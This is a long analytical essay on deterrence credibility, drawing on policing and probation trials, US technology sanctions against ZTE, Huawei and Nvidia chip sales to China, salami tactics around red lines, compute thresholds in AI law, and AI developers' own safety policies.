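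Brennan and colleagues are running a much larger randomized trial, with 2,976 participants in five English cities, but had no results on violence as of April 2026. Their interim report shows how a threat can weaken before participants hear it. Many of the support workers who had to deliver the warning disliked it and feared losing a young person's trust, so some participants heard little about consequences at their first meeting. In Coventry, officers did the enforcement work on overtime. Local teams later rehearsed the warning and set out escalating penalties, and the share of participants they referred for enforcement rose from about 15 to 30 per cent. The teams could not shorten the long court delays.

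### HOPE and the replication that failed

In 2004 a judge in Hawaii began a programme called Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE). He told probationers that every failed drug test or missed appointment would mean a short jail stay, starting almost immediately. Under ordinary probation, officers often let violations accumulate until a judge sent the offender to prison for years. In a randomized trial that Kleiman helped run, HOPE probationers were less than half as likely as others to be arrested for a new crime within a year. By 2015 similar programmes had started in 28 states, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage Over Conventional*.

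Pamela Lattimore and colleagues then repeated the trial with more than 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Their final report, *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018), concluded that HOPE worked only as well as ordinary probation and cost more. According to the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions, HOPE probationers averaged 0.50 new convictions each, compared with 0.3 for those on ordinary probation.

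Poor execution is not a convincing explanation for the difference between Hawaii's results and those of the four other sites. The National Institute of Justice emphasized that HOPE depends on close cooperation among judges, police, jails and probation officers, but the evaluators rated the four sites' work as very good to excellent. Another possible explanation is that Hawaii's ordinary probation had been unusually lax, so prompt punishment could improve more there. The four sites got similar results even though they ran ordinary probation in different ways, which counts somewhat against this, but all four may have been stricter than Hawaii. Probationers in Hawaii may also have responded to the judge himself, who had created the programme and had a personal stake in it, and a trial in four other places cannot rule that out.

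If lax enforcement before HOPE does explain the program's success in Hawaii, a regulator that has never punished anyone could gain a lot from small, prompt penalties, while one that already acts quickly would gain little. HOPE also requires the authorities to punish every violation, so it is less useful to a deterrer that can handle only a few cases.

### From gangs to firms

The best evidence that companies learn from one another's punishment comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases about employers that it fined more than a set amount, usually $40,000. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compared cases just above and just below that amount. It found that other workplaces nearby committed fewer violations after a press release, and that one release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections. Those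 employers may have feared bad publicity more than the fine. Even so, a regulator with few staff could deter many firms by publicizing the punishment of a few, provided that the firms it regulates also care about their public image.

AI developers are few enough for Ceasefire's approach. A regulator overseeing twelve developers could warn every board by name within a week, whereas Boston had to reach 61 gangs. The regulator would find it harder to choose an offence as clear as a shooting, which police usually hear about quickly and can easily recognise. Releasing a model without a test certificate would be almost as clear. Training a forbidden model in a private data centre is easier to hide, and under a ban on "unsafe" models, experts would argue over each case. Naming a more visible offence makes the regulator's threat more credible, but developers may then take risks in areas it isn't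 monitoring.

Penalties also have to be repeatable. Ceasefire could start with a warning and move up to street enforcement and then federal charges, and HOPE could jail the same person again and again. A regulator whose only penalty is withdrawing a licence will hesitate to use it, so daily fines or the suspension of a single product would suit this approach better. The fines must exceed what the firm gains from the violation. The approach may also work less well on firms, because its results were weak in drug markets, where dealers likewise offend for profit and, when one stops, others can take over the customers.

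Much of Ceasefire's power came from the gangs' other offences, which let police punish a shooting with drug charges, probation checks and the seizure of unregistered cars. A mostly law-abiding company gives officials few such options, and a judge might throw out a tax audit that they had announced as punishment for releasing a model.

Companies can also delay punishment in ways that gangs cannot. Court delays weakened the threat to teenagers in England, and a firm with good lawyers can cause such delays itself. While it appeals, its competitors may see it earning money from the forbidden product. Some companies could also seek help from a minister whose department uses their products, which the Vamp Hill Kings could not do.

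Unlike the gangs in Boston, a developer based abroad may have a government that could shelter it or retaliate on its behalf. Boston's police could also reach every gang in the city.

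## US technology sanctions on firms, from ZTE to Nvidia

Washington has often had to deal with companies backed by a powerful government. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls. It can require a licence to export a product. It can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, so that suppliers need a licence to sell that company American goods, or issue a denial order, which bans such sales outright. Since 2017 BIS has used all three measures against technology companies, mostly Chinese ones, and the government has repeatedly eased or withdrawn them.

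Only some of these measures were punishments. A denial order against a company that broke a settlement carries out a threat. A licence requirement for a powerful chip is meant to keep the chip out of China whatever its maker has done, so a government that lifts it is changing policy, not excusing an offender. Observers may draw conclusions from both, but only the denial order is direct evidence of what happens to a company that breaks the rules.

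### ZTE

In March 2017 the Chinese telecoms company ZTE agreed to plead guilty to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran and misleading investigators. It accepted penalties of $1.19 billion, of which the government suspended $300 million, and BIS held a seven-year denial order in reserve in case ZTE broke the settlement. A year later ZTE admitted paying bonuses to employees it had promised to discipline, and in April 2018 BIS activated the order. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and within a month it announced that its main operations had stopped.

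President Trump then wrote that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business, because China had lost too many jobs. In June ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, place $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept BIS-chosen monitors for ten years. BIS lifted the ban in July. The Senate had voted to restore it, but Congress dropped the measure from the final bill.

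Other companies could conclude from this that BIS would shut down a large company for breaking a promise about bonuses, and that an appeal from Xi could reopen it. A company without a president to speak for it had little reason to be reassured by ZTE's rescue. Even ZTE paid nearly $1.9 billion in fines over the two years and lost about 7 billion yuan in 2018. It also kept risking violations, or at least failed to control its staff. In 2022 an American judge found that it had violated its probation, in a case about visa fraud, but let the probation end without further penalty.

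### Huawei's stockpile

In May 2019 BIS put Huawei, a larger Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List. Federal prosecutors had already accused it of evading sanctions on Iran. Within days BIS issued a temporary licence that let Huawei keep existing networks and phones running, and extended it five times, until August 2020. In June 2019, during trade talks with Xi, Trump said that American companies could keep selling to Huawei. Some already were, including Micron, a maker of memory chips, which had resumed part of its shipments after deciding that the listing did not cover them.

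Huawei prepared for worse, which it would have had no reason to do if it had taken these reprieves as proof that Washington was weak. Its inventories grew by about 73 per cent in 2019, to 167 billion yuan. Its chip-design arm told staff that Huawei would now use the substitutes the unit had spent years developing in case American suppliers disappeared. Work on those substitutes began long before the ZTE ban, so the ban cannot have prompted it.

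The caution proved justified. In May and August 2020 BIS extended its controls to chips made abroad with American tools, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactured Huawei's best chips, stopped supplying it. Huawei's revenue fell by about 29 per cent in 2021.

In the Kreps–Wilson model, one retreat convinces everybody that the deterrer is weak. Huawei saw several retreats and still prepared for a tougher policy, which fits better with a model in which watchers treat leniency as uncertain evidence. But a stockpile is cheap compared with the loss it prevents. If holding a year's extra parts costs 5 and being caught without them would cost 100, a company should buy them once it thinks the chance of a ban is above 5 per cent. Huawei's stockpile therefore shows that it took the danger seriously, but not that it thought a ban was likely.

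The tighter rules still allowed a great deal of trade. *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*, an October 2021 Reuters story reposted by Up News Info, reports that in the six months from November 2020 BIS approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers, or 69 per cent of the requests. For suppliers to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which was added to the Entity List in December 2020, it approved more than nine in ten requests, worth nearly $42 billion.

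These figures, which critics in Congress took as evidence that the blacklist was ineffective, overstate the retreat. Of Huawei's 113 licences, 80 covered goods that needed a licence only because Huawei was the buyer, and companies use about half of the licences they obtain. Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* quotes a BIS warning that the existence of licences could not show whether the policy was working. A government that wants to deny a company its best technology without losing other exports would also approve many licences, so outsiders can find it hard to tell this policy from backing down.

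### The H20, banned in April and back in July

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. After the government tightened the rules in late 2023, Nvidia, the largest maker of such chips, developed the H20 for Chinese customers, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* recounts. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. In July officials assured the company that it would get licences. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these chip sales to China.

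Observers could learn from the July decision that the government would trade away a restriction it had justified on national security grounds. The decision was not evidence of whether BIS would punish an offender, because Nvidia had broken no rule. Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) described the decision as part of a general easing while the administration looked for leverage in trade talks.

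Nvidia treated the new promise as no more reliable than the old ban. In its next quarterly filing, it told investors that officials expected 15 per cent or more of the revenue but had published no regulation requiring it. The licences were slow to arrive. Liberal.gr's *Το υπουργείο Εμπορίου των ΗΠΑ φέρεται να καθυστερεί τις άδειες*, which relays a Reuters report in Greek, attributes the delay to turmoil in the Commerce Department, above all a loss of staff.

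By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025. How Chinese customers behaved after July therefore reflects their own government's stance more than their view of Washington.

### The H200 and the customers who could not collect

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for giving the US government 25 per cent of the sales. Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* called this a marked break with the policy of Trump's first term and of President Biden. The same day, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, including H200s. A smuggler who read both announcements could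 conclude that the government would prosecute him but no longer thought the chips so dangerous.

The sanctions' apparent effect on Chinese chipmaking had also become an argument for lifting them. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had come to think that a flat ban was pushing Chinese companies to develop their own chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, disputed this in the letter that Reuters reported. He said Huawei's apparent progress rested on parts it had obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next chip would be worse. If he was right, the government relaxed a working ban because it misread the evidence.

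Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in* (2026) lists the terms set by a BIS rule of January 2026. BIS would consider each application separately instead of presuming a refusal. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers, buyers had to pass checks, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The government collected its 25 per cent as a tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China.

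Nvidia had expected more than a million orders for its H200 chips, and its suppliers had been working around the clock. Then Chinese customs officials blocked the chips, and makers of essential parts stopped production within days of the rule, according to Report's *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. By May, about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy the chips, but none had received any. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

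Congress published the licensing figures in November. The table covers Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. It combines the totals in the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) with the requests for individual buyers in Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved by May 2026 |
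|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | about 950,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| All buyers with Chinese ties | more than 3.4 million | 879,868 |

These requests look like strong evidence that Chinese companies wanted American chips and believed Washington would let them have some, but they don't reliably show how many the companies wanted. A buyer has a reason to ask for more than it needs if it expects BIS to approve only a fraction of its request, and to ask for several years' supply at once if it expects the policy to change again. Alibaba may have had either reason for requesting 950,000 chips, or it may have wanted that many.

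Sales did pick up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. But AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not admit them in bulk, and that several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping the chips, but gave no reason. Nvidia may have feared Congress, tired of a market that Beijing kept closed, or preferred other customers. A researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) pointed out that China had largely refused delivery before Nvidia stopped.

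### Chips rented abroad and chips smuggled in

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as the controls on China tightened, and that data centres there sell computing power to Chinese customers over the internet.

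Companies that went on renting out computing power had good reason to think it lawful. BIS had advised that a company providing computing power was not exporting anything, since no chip, software or technology passed to the customer. In January 2025, in Biden's last days in office, BIS published a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The companies' behaviour should therefore not be read as defiance, and it is little evidence of whether they feared punishment.

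It is also unclear how dropping the rule affected the government's reputation. Trump had never made that threat himself. In the survey experiments of Renshon and colleagues, a country kept most, but not all, of its reputation when its leader changed. A data-centre operator who thought like those respondents would attribute some of the retreat to the United States and the rest to the new president's disagreement with his predecessor.

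Smuggling is better evidence of what companies believe, because smugglers know they are breaking the law and must think the profit is worth the risk. But a smuggler who is confident that inspectors will never find the chips may have no doubt that he would be punished if they did.

The largest case, still unproven, involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud-computing company that has reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips. American officials suspect it of diverting some of them to China. BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and later passed the case to the Justice Department, according to Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that inspections found no illegal transfers. WOKV's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that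 Singapore has confirmed an investigation into possible false declarations about servers that went through Malaysia.

American officials have also claimed that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI trained models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns consistent with such training in Chinese models' published weights. These patterns are indirect evidence of which chips were used, and they don't show where the chips were. If the developers used Blackwell chips, they may have rented them abroad while BIS's guidance seemed to allow it.

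### The rule of November 2026

BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. TPP is a score for each chip's computing power, which BIS adds up across a data centre. That limit equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence as a small order.

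The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to companies with American headquarters or parents. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese customers must obtain licences by 17 February 2027. The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad warns its clients in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that applying by then is not enough.

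Along with the new limits, BIS reinterpreted an old one. It now maintains that its 2023 rule always covered chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese company was the main remote user, and it has told companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions contestable. They would let BIS say that it had never permitted this use, so its past failure to punish it would not count as a retreat. Schelling thought a government could not convincingly disown a commitment in the middle of a crisis, and claiming one three years late may be just as hard. An operator who followed the earlier guidance and now faces a penalty would also learn that BIS's permission offers little protection, which gives operators less reason to ask for it.

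In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar said the rule showed Beijing that America was serious about closing loopholes. Some companies took it seriously. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", and the investment bank Jefferies estimated that it might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Kress replied that Nvidia had so many other orders waiting that total revenue would not suffer. If she is right, Nvidia loses little by obeying, so its obedience won't show that it fears BIS.

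A court might overturn part of the rule. BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority, but only the House has passed the bill. A company might therefore be sure that BIS wants to punish violations but doubt that it has the legal power to do so.

### An agency short of staff

BIS is small for the number of companies it has to watch. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad to check where goods had ended up. It also depends on foreign authorities that may not share its aims. Singapore's police, for example, say their country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it does not condone companies using Singapore to evade them.

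When BIS is short of staff, companies that apply for permission to export have to wait, as Nvidia did in 2025, while smugglers benefit because nobody inspects them. The November rule could widen the smugglers' advantage, since BIS must now consider applications for several more countries and for data centres worldwide, and many of them face the same February deadline.

The rule partly makes up for the shortage by giving work to exporters, who must find out who a foreign data centre's customers are and who controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not tell them, they have to resolve the doubt or risk BIS presuming that they knew of a violation. BIS then has to watch a few large chip suppliers closely instead of every server rack in Malaysia. It can deter those suppliers more easily than it can deter a shell company, because they have much to lose in the United States.

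The affiliates rule of September 2025 would have saved BIS even more effort. It extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Before the rule, BIS had to name subsidiaries one by one, and a listed company could set up a new one faster than officials could add it. Six weeks later the government suspended the rule for a year in exchange for China suspending its licensing regime for exports of rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics (Bass, Berry & Sims, *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspended For One Year Following U.S.-China*, 2025). In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

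Without the affiliates rule, BIS must again name companies individually, but it had added none to the Entity List in more than a year, according to a CNN report cited in Republic World's *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy*. Staff shortages alone cannot explain this, because listing a company takes far less work than prosecuting it, and several departments were asking BIS to list Megaspeed.

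### Bluff, bargaining chip or divided government

Observers can explain these retreats in three ways, and each implies something different about the next threat.

The first possible explanation is that the threats were bluffs. ZTE's denial order clearly was not a bluff, because BIS enforced it. The measures against Huawei were mild at first but became severe. The failure to list Megaspeed fits this explanation better, since BIS had the power to list the company and was under pressure to do so. But BIS may instead have held back because it doubted the evidence, and the Justice Department has not finished its investigation.

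If a measure was a bargaining chip, the government was willing to keep it but preferred to trade it away. The affiliates rule is the clearest example. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the latest suspension ends on the same day as the trade truce and that BIS can bring the rule back without notice. ZTE's rescue also came during trade talks, and Nvidia's customers got the H200 in exchange for a tariff.

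A government that lifts a sanction in exchange for something does not necessarily look weak, since the other side would not bargain to remove a threat it did not believe. But other governments and companies learn to acquire things they can trade for relief. Once Beijing had used rare earths to get one American rule suspended, it had reason to keep the supply under its control and to threaten to restrict it again. A company may likewise decide that money is better spent on winning the president's favour than on compliance. If a government accepts 25 per cent of the revenue from a sale it had called dangerous, companies may also conclude that it never thought the danger very great.

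The third explanation is that the deterrer was divided. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that his department and three other agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that "Commerce has the pen". International Business Times UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer as Trump Officials Clash* relayed an Axios report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted because a listing could worsen trade tensions with China, and that Bessent had confronted him about it in the White House. Commerce denied that this conversation took place.

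Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and the remote-access rule followed within a week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely point out that someone else wrote a rule they are publishing, and WilmerHale reads the phrase as a sign of the split.

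A company watching a divided government has to estimate both how determined the government is and who will decide its case. It would learn little from Lutnick's delay about a case that Bessent controlled. The division can also make policy harder on companies than any single official intended, because the decision can move to the stricter side within days of one scandal, and firms that had grown used to Commerce's patience had no warning.

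Trump combined the second and third explanations. In Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*, he says his two secretaries disagreed about China and Lutnick might have delayed the listing to avoid a "blow-up" with Beijing. If so, officials disagreed about whether to use a bargaining chip. Bessent's position was softer than his criticism of Commerce suggested. Within days of the new rule, he said the proper restrictions were now in place and the older Nvidia chips needed no further ones.

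The two deadlines in early 2027 should help distinguish between the explanations. If data centres keep serving Chinese companies without licences after 17 February and BIS does nothing, with no concession from Beijing, the threat will look like a bluff. If BIS waives the deadline as part of a trade deal, the threat was a bargaining chip. If enforcement depends on which department handles the case, the departments are still divided. The affiliates rule is a simpler test because Washington has already said what it would trade the rule for.

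### Profit, power and one belief that explains opposite behaviour

Chinese companies have bought banned chips, rented restricted ones and built substitutes for both. The same belief about American threats can produce all of these responses, even though some look like contempt and others like fear. Suppose a data-centre operator would gain 30 from illegal rentals but lose 100 if Washington cut it off. A Chinese developer could switch to domestic chips at a cost of 20, or risk losing 100 in a later ban. If both think there is a 25 per cent chance that Washington will act, each faces an expected loss of 25, so the operator breaks the rule to gain 30 and the developer spends 20 to switch.

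A government that keeps imposing and lifting measures may create this belief. Its punishments are then too uncertain to deter the operator, and its supply is too uncertain to keep the developer as a customer.

Changes in behaviour are no easier to interpret. If growing demand for AI raises the operator's gain from 30 to 60, the operator will rent out chips illegally whenever the chance of punishment is below 60 per cent. Demand for computing power soared in the same years that Washington dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and reversed itself on the H20. Any rise in smuggling after those retreats could reflect a worse American reputation, higher chip prices, or both, and nobody outside the trade can observe the profits well enough to separate the two effects.

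The balance of power also changed. In 2018 the United States could stop ZTE within weeks by cutting off its American suppliers, and China had no comparable way to retaliate. By 2025 Huawei was making usable AI chips and Beijing had shown that it could withhold rare earths. Daryl Press would expect this shift alone to make companies take American threats less seriously, even if they remembered none of the reversals. Schelling would expect the reversals to matter too. Both predict the same trend, as they did for Germany in 1939.

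Chinese companies do not always make their own purchasing decisions. Tencent had American permission to receive 150,000 chips, but Beijing decided how many could cross the border. When Beijing tells companies to buy from Huawei, their purchases reflect either what officials believe about American reliability or simply their desire for a domestic chip industry.

Finally, unlike respondents in a survey experiment, all these companies watched the same events, so there is no comparison group of chip buyers for whom BIS never spared ZTE. The November rule offers a limited comparison because it treats companies with American parents differently from their competitors in the same five countries. A researcher could check whether the two groups' orders diverge, but that would measure the effect of the rule and its enforcement, not what companies had learned from how Washington treated others.

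## Small steps that stay below the punishable line

Besides smuggling, companies can get around a limit by redesigning a product until it just complies, or by going slightly over the limit and seeing whether anyone objects. The second approach is a form of salami tactics, and it is hard to deter because no single step seems worth a confrontation.

### Why the first step goes unpunished

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling credited children with inventing this tactic. A child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, since he is not yet "in" the water. If his parents accept that, he stands up, which puts no more of him under water than before. Then he wades about, and soon they are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

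Adults can do the same because almost every commitment leaves something undefined. No government starts a war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered over its border, and even people who guard their rights closely overlook a small breach when a lawsuit would cost too much. A challenger can find out what the deterrer will tolerate by taking small steps that it can disown. It might fly over a border and call the flight an accident if it meets resistance. If it meets none, it has a precedent for flying over again. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners* describes the same danger in attacks that look like crimes or accidents. By the time the victim recognises a campaign, it may already have set a precedent of not responding.

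In the chain-store game, accepting even one competitor shows that the store is weak. But a government that ignores a few stray drunken soldiers reveals almost nothing, because a resolute government would ignore them too. It can therefore lose ground step by step while keeping its reputation for resolve.

The tactic can also fail. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had built up its position in Cuba for a long time without realising that American tolerance was finite. He also thought the Korean War might have begun as an incident meant to stay below the American threshold.

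### Taking without asking

Each step in salami tactics is usually a *fait accompli*. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, defines this as taking a limited gain without permission, in the hope that the other side will give way instead of escalating. A robber with a gun can shoot a man and take his wallet, or threaten him until he hands it over. He can also grab the wallet and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back. The grab doesn't require anyone to believe a threat, though a reputation for violence helps the robber keep the wallet. *Salami Tactics* (2021) uses the term only for a series of such grabs that may snowball, each leaving the victim to accept the new situation or try to reverse it.

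States take land by fait accompli far more often than they obtain it by threats, according to Altman's *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015). His 2017 article counted 112 such seizures between 1918 and 2016, as The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory* (2018) reports. Large conquests have become rarer since 1945 while small seizures have continued, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), which describes his later book on 175 attempted conquests. Altman found that of 36 island seizures since 1918, only Argentina's invasion of the Falklands led to war, and that no third country had fired a shot to defend the victim in the past century.

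We cannot tell from these counts how many seizures a firm threat prevented, and a government that gives up land under quiet pressure leaves less evidence than an invasion. Small steps are also risky, since miscalculated seizures set off many of the wars after 1945.

Altman's explanation of where challengers act is more useful to a regulator. He argued that they look for weaknesses in a red line and take what they can without clearly crossing it. *Advancing without Attacking* (2018) names four such weaknesses. The AI examples are hypothetical.

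| A red line is | when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| arbitrary | nothing marks it out from the points on either side | a score of 100 on a hacking test, when 105 is hardly more dangerous |
| imprecise | nobody can say exactly where it lies | a ban on "unsafe" models |
| unverifiable | the deterrer cannot tell whether someone has crossed it | a limit on training inside private data centres |
| incomplete | it leaves open another route to the same gain | a limit on one feature of a chip |

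Altman found that two thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical grey area, either a stretch of unclear border or an island between two countries. That fits his theory, but states are also most likely to have rival claims in such places, so the vagueness may not explain all of the grabs.

### Ten developers and one limit

Many challengers speed up the process. Suppose a regulator forbids the release of any model that scores above 100 on a test of hacking ability. Each point above 100 does 1 unit of harm, and taking a developer to court costs the regulator 10 units. Ten developers release models in turn, each scoring 5 per cent above the highest score the regulator has tolerated so far.

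| Developer | Score | Total rise above the original limit | Harm added by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 105 | 5% | 5.0 |
| 2nd | 110 | 10% | 5.3 |
| 5th | 128 | 28% | 6.1 |
| 10th | 163 | 63% | 7.8 |

No developer took a large step, and no single step did enough harm to justify a court case. If the series continued, the sixteenth step would be the first to do more than 10 units of harm, and by then the tolerated score would have doubled.

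A regulator that looked ahead would act sooner. If punishing the first developer would stop the rest, spending 10 units would prevent 63. Punishment would be worthwhile if the regulator saw more than about a 9 per cent chance that tolerating the first step would lead to all the others. This is Schelling's interdependence of commitments on a small scale. But a judge is likely to ask only whether five points justify the penalty, and the regulator cannot prove that nine more developers will follow.

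A single developer could take the same ten steps, but would be slower and easier to catch. If each developer releases a model every ten months, one acting alone needs seven and a half years to get from the first step to the tenth, while ten with staggered releases need nine months. The lone developer would also have ten breaches on its record, whereas each of the ten would have only one and could point out that it went barely further than a competitor the regulator left alone.

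Competitors also have a reason to complain about one another, as Boston's gangs did about the Buckshot Crew, but a developer that expects to take the next step itself may prefer to keep quiet.

### Chips built to fit the rules

Nvidia has redesigned its chips for China several times to fit American limits. In October 2022 BIS restricted chips that exceeded a set level of processing power and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at exactly 600. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It then reduced the data rate of the newer H100 in the same way and sold it as the H800.

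A year later BIS dropped the data-exchange test and tightened its limits on processing power. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power, but it had more memory and could read from that memory faster, which matters a great deal when a trained model is answering users. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that she would control any chip redesigned around a limit "the very next day", but BIS did not restrict the H20 until April 2025.

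Until officials reversed that restriction, the limits moved in the opposite direction from those in the ratchet of ten developers. BIS tightened its rules after each redesign and never accepted a redesigned chip as the new standard. But the chips had already shipped each time, and the buyers kept them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

The red lines were incomplete in Altman's sense because each one covered the chip features that were easiest to measure and left others unrestricted. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, saw a similar preference for tangible indicators in nuclear policy. He thought early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb had focused too much on where to draw the line, when the significance of what Iran built depended on its goals. BIS has the same difficulty because it wants to slow China's AI development but can only write rules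 about chips.

### Counting operations

Lawmakers have also drawn lines based on how much computation went into training a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested.

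The drawback is that a model can improve a great deal with little extra training. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek then trained it further on problems with checkable answers, rewarding correct ones. This raised the score of an early version of the resulting model, R1, on an American mathematics competition from 16 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek said turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000, about 5 per cent of its stated cost for training V3. Running a finished model for longer on each question can also improve its answers, without adding any training operations.

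Both laws count a developer's later training of the same model towards the total, so the developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting one large run into several small ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

The total is harder to track when several companies modify a model in turn. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. Five companies could each add 30 per cent and stay under that limit, but together they would add one and a half times the original amount.

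Choosing a different number would not solve the underlying problem. *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that AI has advanced through many small improvements, and that a model can do extremely well on standard tests long before it is dangerous enough to justify a red line. There is no obvious jump between those two points at which to draw the line.

### Limits that developers set for themselves

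The largest developers also publish safety policies, in which they name dangerous capabilities and promise precautions for models that have them. Each company sets a limit that it may itself want to exceed.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its policy allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. The argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards at one company prevent little harm once a similar system is available without them. An objection is that the least careful developer then influences everyone else's standards.

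How far the standards would slip depends on the last of OpenAI's promises. If all ten developers adopted the clause and kept that promise, the other nine would keep better safeguards than the first offender, so risk would rise once and then stay level. It would keep rising only if developers were willing to let their safeguards become weaker than one another's. However, each developer would judge for itself whether its safeguards were still better.

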